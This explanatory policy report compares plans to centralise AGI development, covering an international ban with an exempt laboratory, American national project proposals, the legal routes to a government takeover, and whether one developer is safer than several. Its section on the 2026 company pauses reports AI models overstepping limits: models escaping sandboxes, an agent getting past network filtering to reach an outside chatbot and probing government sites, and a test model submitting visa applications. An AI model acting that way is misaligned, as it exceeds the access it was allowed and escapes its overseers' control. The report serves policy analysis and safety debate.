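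Surprise inspections of a suspected site would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The draft compensates for this weakness by relying on each country's spy agencies and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. As a last resort, it permits sabotage and military strikes against AI facilities, including those in countries that never signed. A ban would create dangerous powers even without a laboratory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they think the present course, which could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people, is a bigger threat to freedom.

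### How the 10²⁴ limit has aged

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Miotti recommended for the 2023 summit was about the compute used to train ChatGPT. Since then, the cap has become harder to adopt and less protective.

The cap is harder to adopt now because so many models exceed it, between 50 and 100 by mid-2025 according to the draft agreement. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers often keep the figures for their strongest models secret, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. A developer that started at DeepSeek-V3's level when it came out in December 2024 and kept up this pace for two years would now be using 50 to 75 times the proposed limit. In 2023 the cap would have held training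 compute near its existing level, but now it would restrict new models to far less compute than models already in use.

The limit is less protective now because the same amount of computation produces a better model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or by a factor of about 30 over the three years and two months since October 2023. A developer who stayed just under the limit today could build a model that would have taken about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Hausenloy and colleagues proposed it. To hold capability at the level they had in mind, governments would have to cut the limit to about 3 × 10²² FLOP. By the end of 2027, they would have to cut it to close to 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty now lets runs go ahead without approval.

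These are averages, and progress can be much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), brought a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. A limit on training also doesn't cover improvements from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o-series models, first released in 2024, get much of their ability this way.

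The draft treaty would restrict research to slow this ageing. The restrictions would cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted. The Technical Body would decide which of the restricted work to monitor and which to prohibit, and countries could not fund, teach or publish anything prohibited. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations.

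Scher and colleagues dislike including restrictions on research in their plan, since they consider them normally a bad idea. But they think the alternative is worse, because the limit would eventually have to cover home computers. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor. However, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be hard to catch. A research ban would probably slow the threshold's decline but not stop it.

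MAGIC would rely mainly on lowering the threshold, but its laboratory, the only one exempt from the ban, could make the problem worse by discovering methods that defeat the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its researchers to look for ways to get the same capability from smaller black-box models. They recognise that if those methods got out, others could use them to make the largest models far more capable, so MAGIC would have to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from its own member states.

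An assumption behind the draft treaty has also weakened. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so it was enough to watch for new training. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Governments that adopted the ban now would also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of new ones.

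### What the laboratory adds to the ban

The best safety reason for exempting a laboratory is that researchers may need powerful models to learn how to control them. Under a ban, though, they could still study the existing models above the limit, many of which anyone can download, and train new ones below it. The draft treaty also lets the Technical Body approve larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objects. An occasional large experiment therefore doesn't require a permanent laboratory with exclusive rights.

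A long programme of such experiments might, because MAGIC's researchers would want to build a new kind of system that matched GPT-4, and that could take many large training runs before anything worked. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, so work on smaller ones could miss them. But they also expect that people could not recover from a failure at that level. The prediction about where these problems appear supports having a laboratory if its staff can approach the danger gradually and recognise when to stop; otherwise it is a reason not to have one.

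Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safety research would probably progress faster with a variety of approaches and research groups than with one centralised effort. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction, though this would make security harder. It would also weaken their argument for a single facility, because someone would have to oversee several laboratories at once.

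MAGIC's second contribution would be a reason to join. Countries that have no chance of building AGI themselves would get a say in its development and a share of what it produced. The draft treaty offers a more immediate reason, because only members could own large clusters of AI chips or buy new ones. A country that left would have to give up its clusters or make them permanently unusable. For a country whose businesses already depend on AI, continued access to chips may matter more than promised benefits from a laboratory that might spend years proving its first model safe. Those benefits might matter more to a country with few chips and little AI industry, which has less to lose by staying out.

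Finally, a laboratory offers a way out of the ban. A moratorium without one could last indefinitely, and governments that wanted AGI's benefits might lose patience with it. Scher and colleagues intend their ban to last, possibly for decades, until the danger has passed. Their possible conditions for lifting it include years of success in alignment research, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI development project. Their plan therefore also includes some form of international developer, but only at the end of the ban.

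MAGIC would open its laboratory at the start, when its proposers say the safer designs it depends on are still mostly theoretical. This would give the staff years of practice before anyone asked them to build AGI. But the laboratory would also have to guard the world's most capable models during those years, while its own researchers had strong professional reasons to want the next one. Waiting carries a different risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a secret project might build superintelligence despite the ban, and that leaders who feared this might abandon the agreement to build it first.

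## How a national project would take over development

Fear of a rival also motivates the American proposals for a national AGI project. Their supporters expect China to make a serious attempt to build AGI, doubt that private companies can keep their work from China, and want the US government to take charge. They are much less clear about which parts of the companies' work the government should take over.

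### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

Aschenbrenner predicts in Situational Awareness that the government will respond to AI as it did to Covid, late and then all at once. In early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted trillions of dollars. With AI, the trigger might be a model that helped novices make biological weapons, or proof that Chinese spies had got into the leading labs. Between late 2026 and 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work with a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

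Aschenbrenner doubts that these researchers would become military employees, though he allows that they might. His model is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud companies, the AI labs and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. The labs would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), which he compares to the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He expects AI companies to turn to civilian products once the danger has passed, just as Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

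The companies would do much of the building, but the government would control what they built. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and thinks no chief executive or nonprofit board should control it. He trusts the state's chain of command more than the labs' own governance, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested it.

He says less about how the chain of command would work. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He also hopes for an alliance like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Allies with such a veto could restrain an American president. But he admits that hardly anyone has tried to work out the project's checks and balances.

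American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but, as Aschenbrenner notes, the government never lets them possess a complete one. He concedes that his project would be far more privatized. The government can keep a bomb's final assembly for itself, but a model has no such step, because whoever runs the computers has the finished weapon as soon as training ends. For the chain of command to have real authority over the model, the government would have to control the machines that hold the weights, even if company staff did all the training.

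### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". This was the first of ten key recommendations in a report that all 12 members approved.

The Commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would also give AI-related goods a "DX Rating", the top priority for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before others.

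The Commission's proposed Manhattan Project is mostly a procurement plan. The recommendation included no director or site, whereas the wartime project had a general in charge and its own secret towns and factories. It also included no merged laboratory, no ban on other developers, and no rule about who would control AGI once somebody had it. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported for Reuters that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The recommendation included no safety conditions, although elsewhere in the same report the Commission wanted auditors to investigate the safety certificates of consumer products from China. On the day the report came out, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the proposed race threadbare.

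The Commission can only advise Congress. In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners about the plan and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China, and little interest in regulating AI. Since then, the closest things to a national project have been the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force. Both came from the president, and neither is a programme to acquire AGI.

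### Which of the reasons are about safety

Supporters give four reasons for a national project: beating a rival, securing model weights, preventing accidents, and putting AGI under democratic control.

The Commission's main reason is to beat China, which by itself is an argument about national power. Aschenbrenner makes it a safety argument by adding that a country with a clear lead could use some of that lead for safety, for instance by delaying its next training run while it checked the last model. This works only if the leading country is willing to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, therefore recommends that any such project keep the option to abandon rapid AGI development if the evidence suggests that nobody can do it safely. The Commission's programme, as described, has no such option.

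Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object to the race itself. They argue that at most one country can win, that it may not be the United States, and that the race could start a war or end with humans losing control of AI. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat.

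Security is partly a safety matter, because a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to adopt the developer's precautions. *Situational Awareness* treats the threat of theft as almost enough by itself to justify the project, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without the government's help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights. But the government can help without owning the labs. Defence contractors already work in secure rooms with government-vetted staff while remaining private companies.

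The argument from accidents is most directly about safety. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he does not think it could cope with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors and the situation changes every week. In his example, the project's alignment tests give ambiguous results, and it considers delaying the next training run by three months. Then the project learns from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

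Somebody would have to weigh the test results against intelligence reports, and an ordinary regulator would probably see only the test results. That is a good reason to have an overseer with a security clearance and the power to stop a training run, but the overseer would not have to train the model. Merging the labs would also end the competition between them, though it might leave the race with China unchanged. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent.

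Democratic control is about safety only in the broader sense that it protects people from whoever commands the AI. The argument for it concerns how AGI is used, so it requires the state to decide what the military may do with AGI and to hold the weights securely enough to enforce that decision. It gives the state no particular reason to train AGI itself or to collect the profits.

### The means of takeover

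The government could take over in several ways, and could combine them. The table shows which functions each one would move to the state.

| Means | Oversight | Building | Use | Benefit-holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | State, but only over the work it buys | Firm | State for what it buys; firm for the rest | Firm, unless the contract gives the state rights |
| Priority orders | Much as under a contract | Firm, with the state's orders first | State for what it orders; firm for the rest | Firm, which still receives payment |
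| Control of materials | State, in effect, by choosing who gets computing power | Only firms that the state supplies | State can set conditions for supply | Firm |
| Equity stake | No change, unless the shares carry a veto | Firm | Firm, unless the shares carry a veto | State and other shareholders |
| Merger into a joint venture | State | Joint venture, with the firms' staff | State for military use; firms for civilian use later | Depends on the deal |
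| Outright nationalization | State | State, or a contractor it hires | State | State |

**Contracts** are the mildest method and the least contested legally. The government pays a company to train a model or provide access to one, and can write security rules, staff vetting and safety tests into the terms. The company may refuse, and it may train another model for a different customer without those terms. The Commission's request for multiyear authority makes sense because a company might hesitate to build a large data centre with only a single year's budget behind it.

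**Priority orders** let the executive make companies accept contracts that national defence requires, as Hastings-Woodhouse explains. Their legal basis is the Defense Production Act of 1950. If a chipmaker has promised its next 100,000 chips to a private lab and the government then places a DX-rated order for the same chips, the government gets them first and the lab waits. The chipmaker still gets paid, and the lab may still train whatever it likes when its chips arrive.

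**Control of materials** could go much further, because the act also gives the president power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to the defence effort. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government project could use this power to monopolize the computing power that frontier training needs. This would stop private frontier training and give the government a monopoly on development without a legal ban, a compute threshold or a change in any company's ownership.

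The legality of this is contested. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act appears to allow it, but that its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Under the act, the president can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Companies could challenge both findings, and the government would find it easier to defend prioritising one order than barring competitors from a whole field.

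The government can also use the Defense Production Act for oversight alone. In 2023 President Biden invoked it in an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government and share the results of their safety tests. The companies kept the other three functions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

**Equity stakes** mainly give the government a share of the benefits. In mid-2026, after his administration had taken stakes in Intel and US Steel, Trump said he would meet the heads of AI companies to discuss a government stake in them too. Masnick (2026) recounts this in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism*, along with a later report that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 percent stake.

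The two earlier deals show that the government's control over a company depends on the kind of share it holds. At Intel, the government received about a tenth of the company and no seat on the board. At US Steel, it received a "golden share", which pays nothing but lets the president veto some decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI lab could cover the release of models, which would give the state some control over how they are used. Ordinary shares would leave the lab in control of its decisions and give the government a financial reason to regulate it less strictly.

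Aschenbrenner proposes **a merger**, in which the labs would pool their researchers, chips and weights and stop being separate developers. Antitrust law normally applies to mergers between competitors. The Defense Production Act offers some protection for agreements that companies make at the government's request, but a full merger of the leading labs would go much further. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to take part anyway, because trillions of dollars would be involved. A lab could in principle stay out, but it might gain little by doing so if the government could also decide who got chips.

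**Outright nationalization** could move all four functions at once, but it faces the highest legal barriers. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The original Defense Production Act had let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. After nationalization, the government could still hire contractors to do the development, as it does to run the nuclear weapons laboratories it owns at Los Alamos and Livermore.

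### What exists in late 2026

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to use AI for scientific research. The administration called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*). According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the effort began at the Department of Energy and now involves more than 15 federal agencies, whose contributions include research awards.

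Some of the money comes from the military. Skinner reports that the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion in 2027. Part of that is for a biosecurity computing system it is developing with the Livermore laboratory. But according to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, the order also calls for opportunities for international scientific collaboration, which would be unusual in a secret weapons programme. The American Institute of Physics reported that Deborah Ross, a Democratic member of Congress, welcomed the mission but warned that cuts to the Department of Energy would hurt it. The administration had proposed cutting the department's science office by 7 percent.

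The mission includes some AI development, since the order provides for training scientific models on government data. These models are research tools, and the order does not make the government a developer of frontier general-purpose models or stop anyone else from developing them. The mission is also too small to develop frontier models. Aschenbrenner expected leading developers to be using single clusters worth more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, about twenty times what the White House announced for the whole mission.

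The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal policy, so it is less like The Project than its name suggests. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's name for AI in general. Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force, and its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted.

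At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) describes its first tasks in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for AI labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

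The Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Much of the arrangement depends on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

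So far, the Force has taken on only a small part of oversight, collecting information. It doesn't train models and hasn't barred anyone from training them. It could still matter later because its leaders come from departments with powers of their own. For example, the Pentagon buys AI and can place priority orders, and the Federal Trade Commission can take companies to court.

It is too early to say whether Aschenbrenner's forecast has failed, since his window for the start of the project runs to 2028. The government has become more involved, and an intelligence chief now leads its AI task force. The labs have signed a voluntary accord, much as he described, but they have not merged, and Congress has not approved the trillions of dollars he predicted.

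### The argument over nationalization

By the autumn of 2026, some of the strongest calls for a takeover came from the left and had little to do with China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published in late October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs, and fears for people's jobs and freedom as well as their lives. He attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

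Ackerman also cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent, but he is not sure whether to believe such warnings and thinks they could be a way to inflate share prices. The public cannot see inside the labs, so it cannot tell whether they are building AI that could cause human extinction or committing fraud. Either possibility strengthens his case for taking the companies away from their owners.

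Some readers took Ackerman's first column as a call to bail the companies out. One told him that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s. Ackerman replied three days after the column, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, which the people must win, and names the Defense Production Act as the legal tool to use.

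The act seems poorly suited to confiscation. The government can use it to make companies accept paid contracts, but the president can no longer use it to requisition their property. Ackerman's proposal would probably need a new law from Congress, and the courts would probably still order compensation. He also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State". Nationalization alone would not undo that, because the government that runs the security agencies would own the AI.

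Free-market critics reject both government control and government ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, or even state ownership, in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not settle whether AGI is like earlier information technology or more like nuclear weapons, which the government kept for itself.

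Masnick objects to even a partial government stake. He calls nationalizing industries a "genuinely terrible socialist idea" and finds it hypocritical that Trump's supporters, who accuse Democrats of communism, have adopted it. The debate therefore doesn't divide along party lines. Trump has proposed government shares in AI companies while his administration avoids regulating them. This would give the state some of the benefits but leave most of the oversight undone.

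Ackerman's complaints also call for different remedies. If the worry is that AI will take people's jobs and enrich a few owners, the government could tax the profits or hold shares while the companies kept developing AI. If the worry is instead that private individuals control a weapon, the government would need to control the weights and decide how they are used, regardless of who trained them.

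## Whether one developer is safer than several

Supporters of MAGIC and of an American national project disagree about who should build AGI, but both expect one developer to be safer than several. A developer with no rivals would have less reason to race, could pause without anyone overtaking it, and might find its model weights easier to guard.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined these claims in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think it is very unclear whether merging the projects would do more good than harm, but their best guess is that it would do more harm. Their colleague William MacAskill leans towards a single project, though he isn't confident either. He wrote Forethought's plan for an Intelsat for AGI and wants the project to have "at least a short-term monopoly" on development.

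### Racing between domestic firms

A company has a reason to skip an extra month of testing a model before using it if a rival might release something better in that month. Merging the two companies removes that reason. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, but they expect the benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside one project can still race each other. A government could also regulate the race between separate companies, for instance by making the month of testing compulsory for all of them.

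Competition can also make companies more careful. They have a motive to look for faults in one another's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in those practices afterward.

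Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

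Another limit of a race to the top is that it rewards only what outsiders can see. Job candidates and customers can read a published safety report, but they can't tell whether a company cut short its tests in the middle of training. A merger would remove one motive for cutting tests short, and inspectors inside each company might catch it if it happened.

### How long the leader can pause

MacAskill wants a monopoly mainly because it would let the developer pause. He believes that even being able to stop for a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable.

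A merger could let the leading developer pause for longer before a rival catches up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the leading American firm is 2 months ahead of its nearest American rival and 8 months ahead of its nearest foreign one. If it stops alone, it can pause for 2 months before the American rival catches up. If all the American firms merge, the merged project can pause for 8 months before the foreign rival catches up. But a law that makes every American firm stop at once also allows an 8-month pause, and the firms stay separate. If the foreign rival speeds up in response and gains 3 months, only 5 months remain.

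The foreign rival might respond differently to the two measures. Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging the Western projects would prompt China to speed up. But Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that an American pause would show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If both are right, the merger in the example gives 5 months and the law gives 8.

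A merger could also lengthen the lead, because it could pool the firms' computing power. MacAskill's plan relies on this. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as anyone would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. He would gladly accept the earlier arrival if the developers gained more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start.

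Hadshar and Davidson list several things that could offset the gain. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might have fewer new ideas. China might merge its own projects, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Pausing might also be politically harder, even with a longer lead, if the project's founders had promoted it to the public as a way to beat China.

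In the example, merging helps only if safety requires a pause of more than 2 months and no more than 8. The leading firm can manage a shorter pause alone, and for a longer one it needs the foreign rival to slow down too. The real figures may be similar. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

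Experts disagree about how much time safety requires. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. An American lead of 6 to 12 months would at most equal the low end of that range. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, more than any domestic measure could provide, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

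The foreign rival's progress may also depend on the leader's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. If the foreign rival in the example worked a quarter more slowly during the pause, the 8-month lead would last almost 11 months. This applies equally to the merger and the law.

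### The company pauses of 2026

Two leading companies held back training in 2026 while their competitors carried on. OpenAI stopped first, in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where developers run a model. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) warned in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the rivals might find it hard to agree.

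OpenAI then had another escape on 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past weak network filtering and reached a public chatbot outside its sandbox, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT open to the public. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months.

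OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI later said the training pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days.

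On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.) Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

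These pauses show that companies can pause despite competition. But they lasted 11 days and six weeks, both shorter than a lead of a few months, so they were about as long as one would expect from the example for a firm acting alone. No company has yet had to choose between pausing and keeping its position relative to competitors.

Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. He explains that Anthropic delayed a pretraining run "while not stopping R&D", so its researchers could keep looking for better methods with help from existing models. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that one company's pause is useless because its rivals keep going.

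A monopoly that did the same would probably gain just as little. The group's other estimates also suggest that the effect depends heavily on how much research a measure restricts. Amodei, for example, proposes a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. Gould and Bostock ran the group's model with a 60-day wait and found that superintelligence would be delayed by only 126 days, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter measure, which would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

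| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts one pretraining run six weeks late, and its research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive (Lifland) |
| Every new model waits 14 days before it helps with AI research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) |
| Every new model waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months before the same point (Lifland) |
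| Companies spend at most 15 percent of their computing power on capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year before an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

These are rough figures from people who want AI development to slow down, and the measures delay different events. Even so, the longest delay in the table comes from a limit on research that leaves the companies separate. Larsen and Dean would have companies disclose how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order every American AI company to pause today with hardly any preparation. In the simplest version of the pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers.

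One weakness of rules for several companies is that somebody has to compare the companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but he concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare across labs. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game it, though they still think the limit would be good. A single project would not need a measure that works across labs, but an outside overseer would still need some way to tell whether the project had stopped.

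### Counting accidents

A merger also reduces the number of developers that could have an accident. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three developers each have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident, and that the risks are independent. The chance that all three avoid an accident is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, which leaves about a 14 percent chance of at least one. A single project is therefore safer only if its own risk is below about 14 percent.

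If three developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing an accident and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 14 percent. A single project could then be more than twice as dangerous as any one of them and still be safer than the three together. That advantage shrinks if the risks are correlated. If 3 of each developer's 5 percentage points come from a shared flaw and the rest from separate mistakes, the chance of at least one accident is about 9 percent. If all three use the same flawed method and would fail together, the chance is 5 percent, the same as for one developer, and the single project is safer only if its own risk is below 5 percent.

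Some correlation between developers' safety failures seems likely, because companies use similar methods and make similar mistakes. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests in 2026 and found three cases in which models had escaped the test environment, which outside partners had set up with faulty network isolation. OpenAI's agents also escaped their sandboxes in the same few months.

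Regulation could also change the result. If binding rules cut the risk of an accident from 5 percent to 2 percent for each of three independent developers, the chance of at least one accident would fall to about 6 percent, close to that of a single project with a 5 percent risk.

Nobody knows whether a merged project would be more or less risky than a single company. It would face less pressure from domestic competitors and could bring the best safety researchers together. But the results of a training run ten times as large as any before it would be harder to predict than those of a smaller increase, and fewer outside experts would be able to spot a mistake. The count also leaves out whether an accident could be contained. If a system escaped from one of three developers, the other two might have systems good enough to help contain it. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences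 against AI that others build carelessly.

### Guarding the weights

The case for a single project seems strongest on security. If several companies have powerful models, a thief needs to break into only one and can pick the one with the weakest defences. Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and probably the government's best protection.

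But a merged project would also be a more valuable target. They expect foreign governments to attack it harder and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. Merging would reduce the number of separate security systems that could fail, but some weak points increase with the number of people and buildings instead. If the merged project grew larger than the separate ones combined, it might give attackers more ways to get in.

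Hadshar and Davidson distinguish between weaker and stronger thieves. A merger would probably stop more of the weaker ones, such as a criminal group that can break into an ordinary company but not a government facility. It might do less against China, which has some of the most capable attackers and would have more reason to use them after a merger. Keeping dangerous models from weaker thieves is still valuable, especially if AI makes attacks much easier than defence.

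Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies as well, or require them to buy the protection, though they say they aren't security experts. Companies would have a strong incentive to comply if they could not sell AGI otherwise. The objection to several sites is about resources, since three secure sites would presumably cost more than one and the government might run short of skilled people to guard them.

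MacAskill expects a monopoly to secure its weights more easily, but concedes that including several countries could make security harder than in a purely American project. If the technology allowed it, he would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding members, so that no one could use them unless two-thirds of the members agreed. This would mainly stop the United States from seizing the model.

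Theft can also reduce the time available for a pause. If a foreign rival steals the leader's best model, an 8-month lead can disappear immediately, whether the country has one developer or five. Anthropic used part of its six-week delay to improve the security of its weights, so a pause can help protect a lead even though it uses some of it up.

### Whether a monopoly provokes a race abroad

Good security could create a different danger. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) attribute two assumptions to supporters of an American race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They don't argue for either assumption, but conclude that if both were true, a race would be extremely dangerous for the country that started it.

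If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They could try to keep up by stealing its work. The harder its security made this, the more reason they would have to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. Putting everything on one heavily guarded site would also make a single strike more effective.

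Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this and reject each. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. The United States might keep its progress secret, but the project's energy use, construction and supply chains would probably reveal it. Rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave anyone time for safety.

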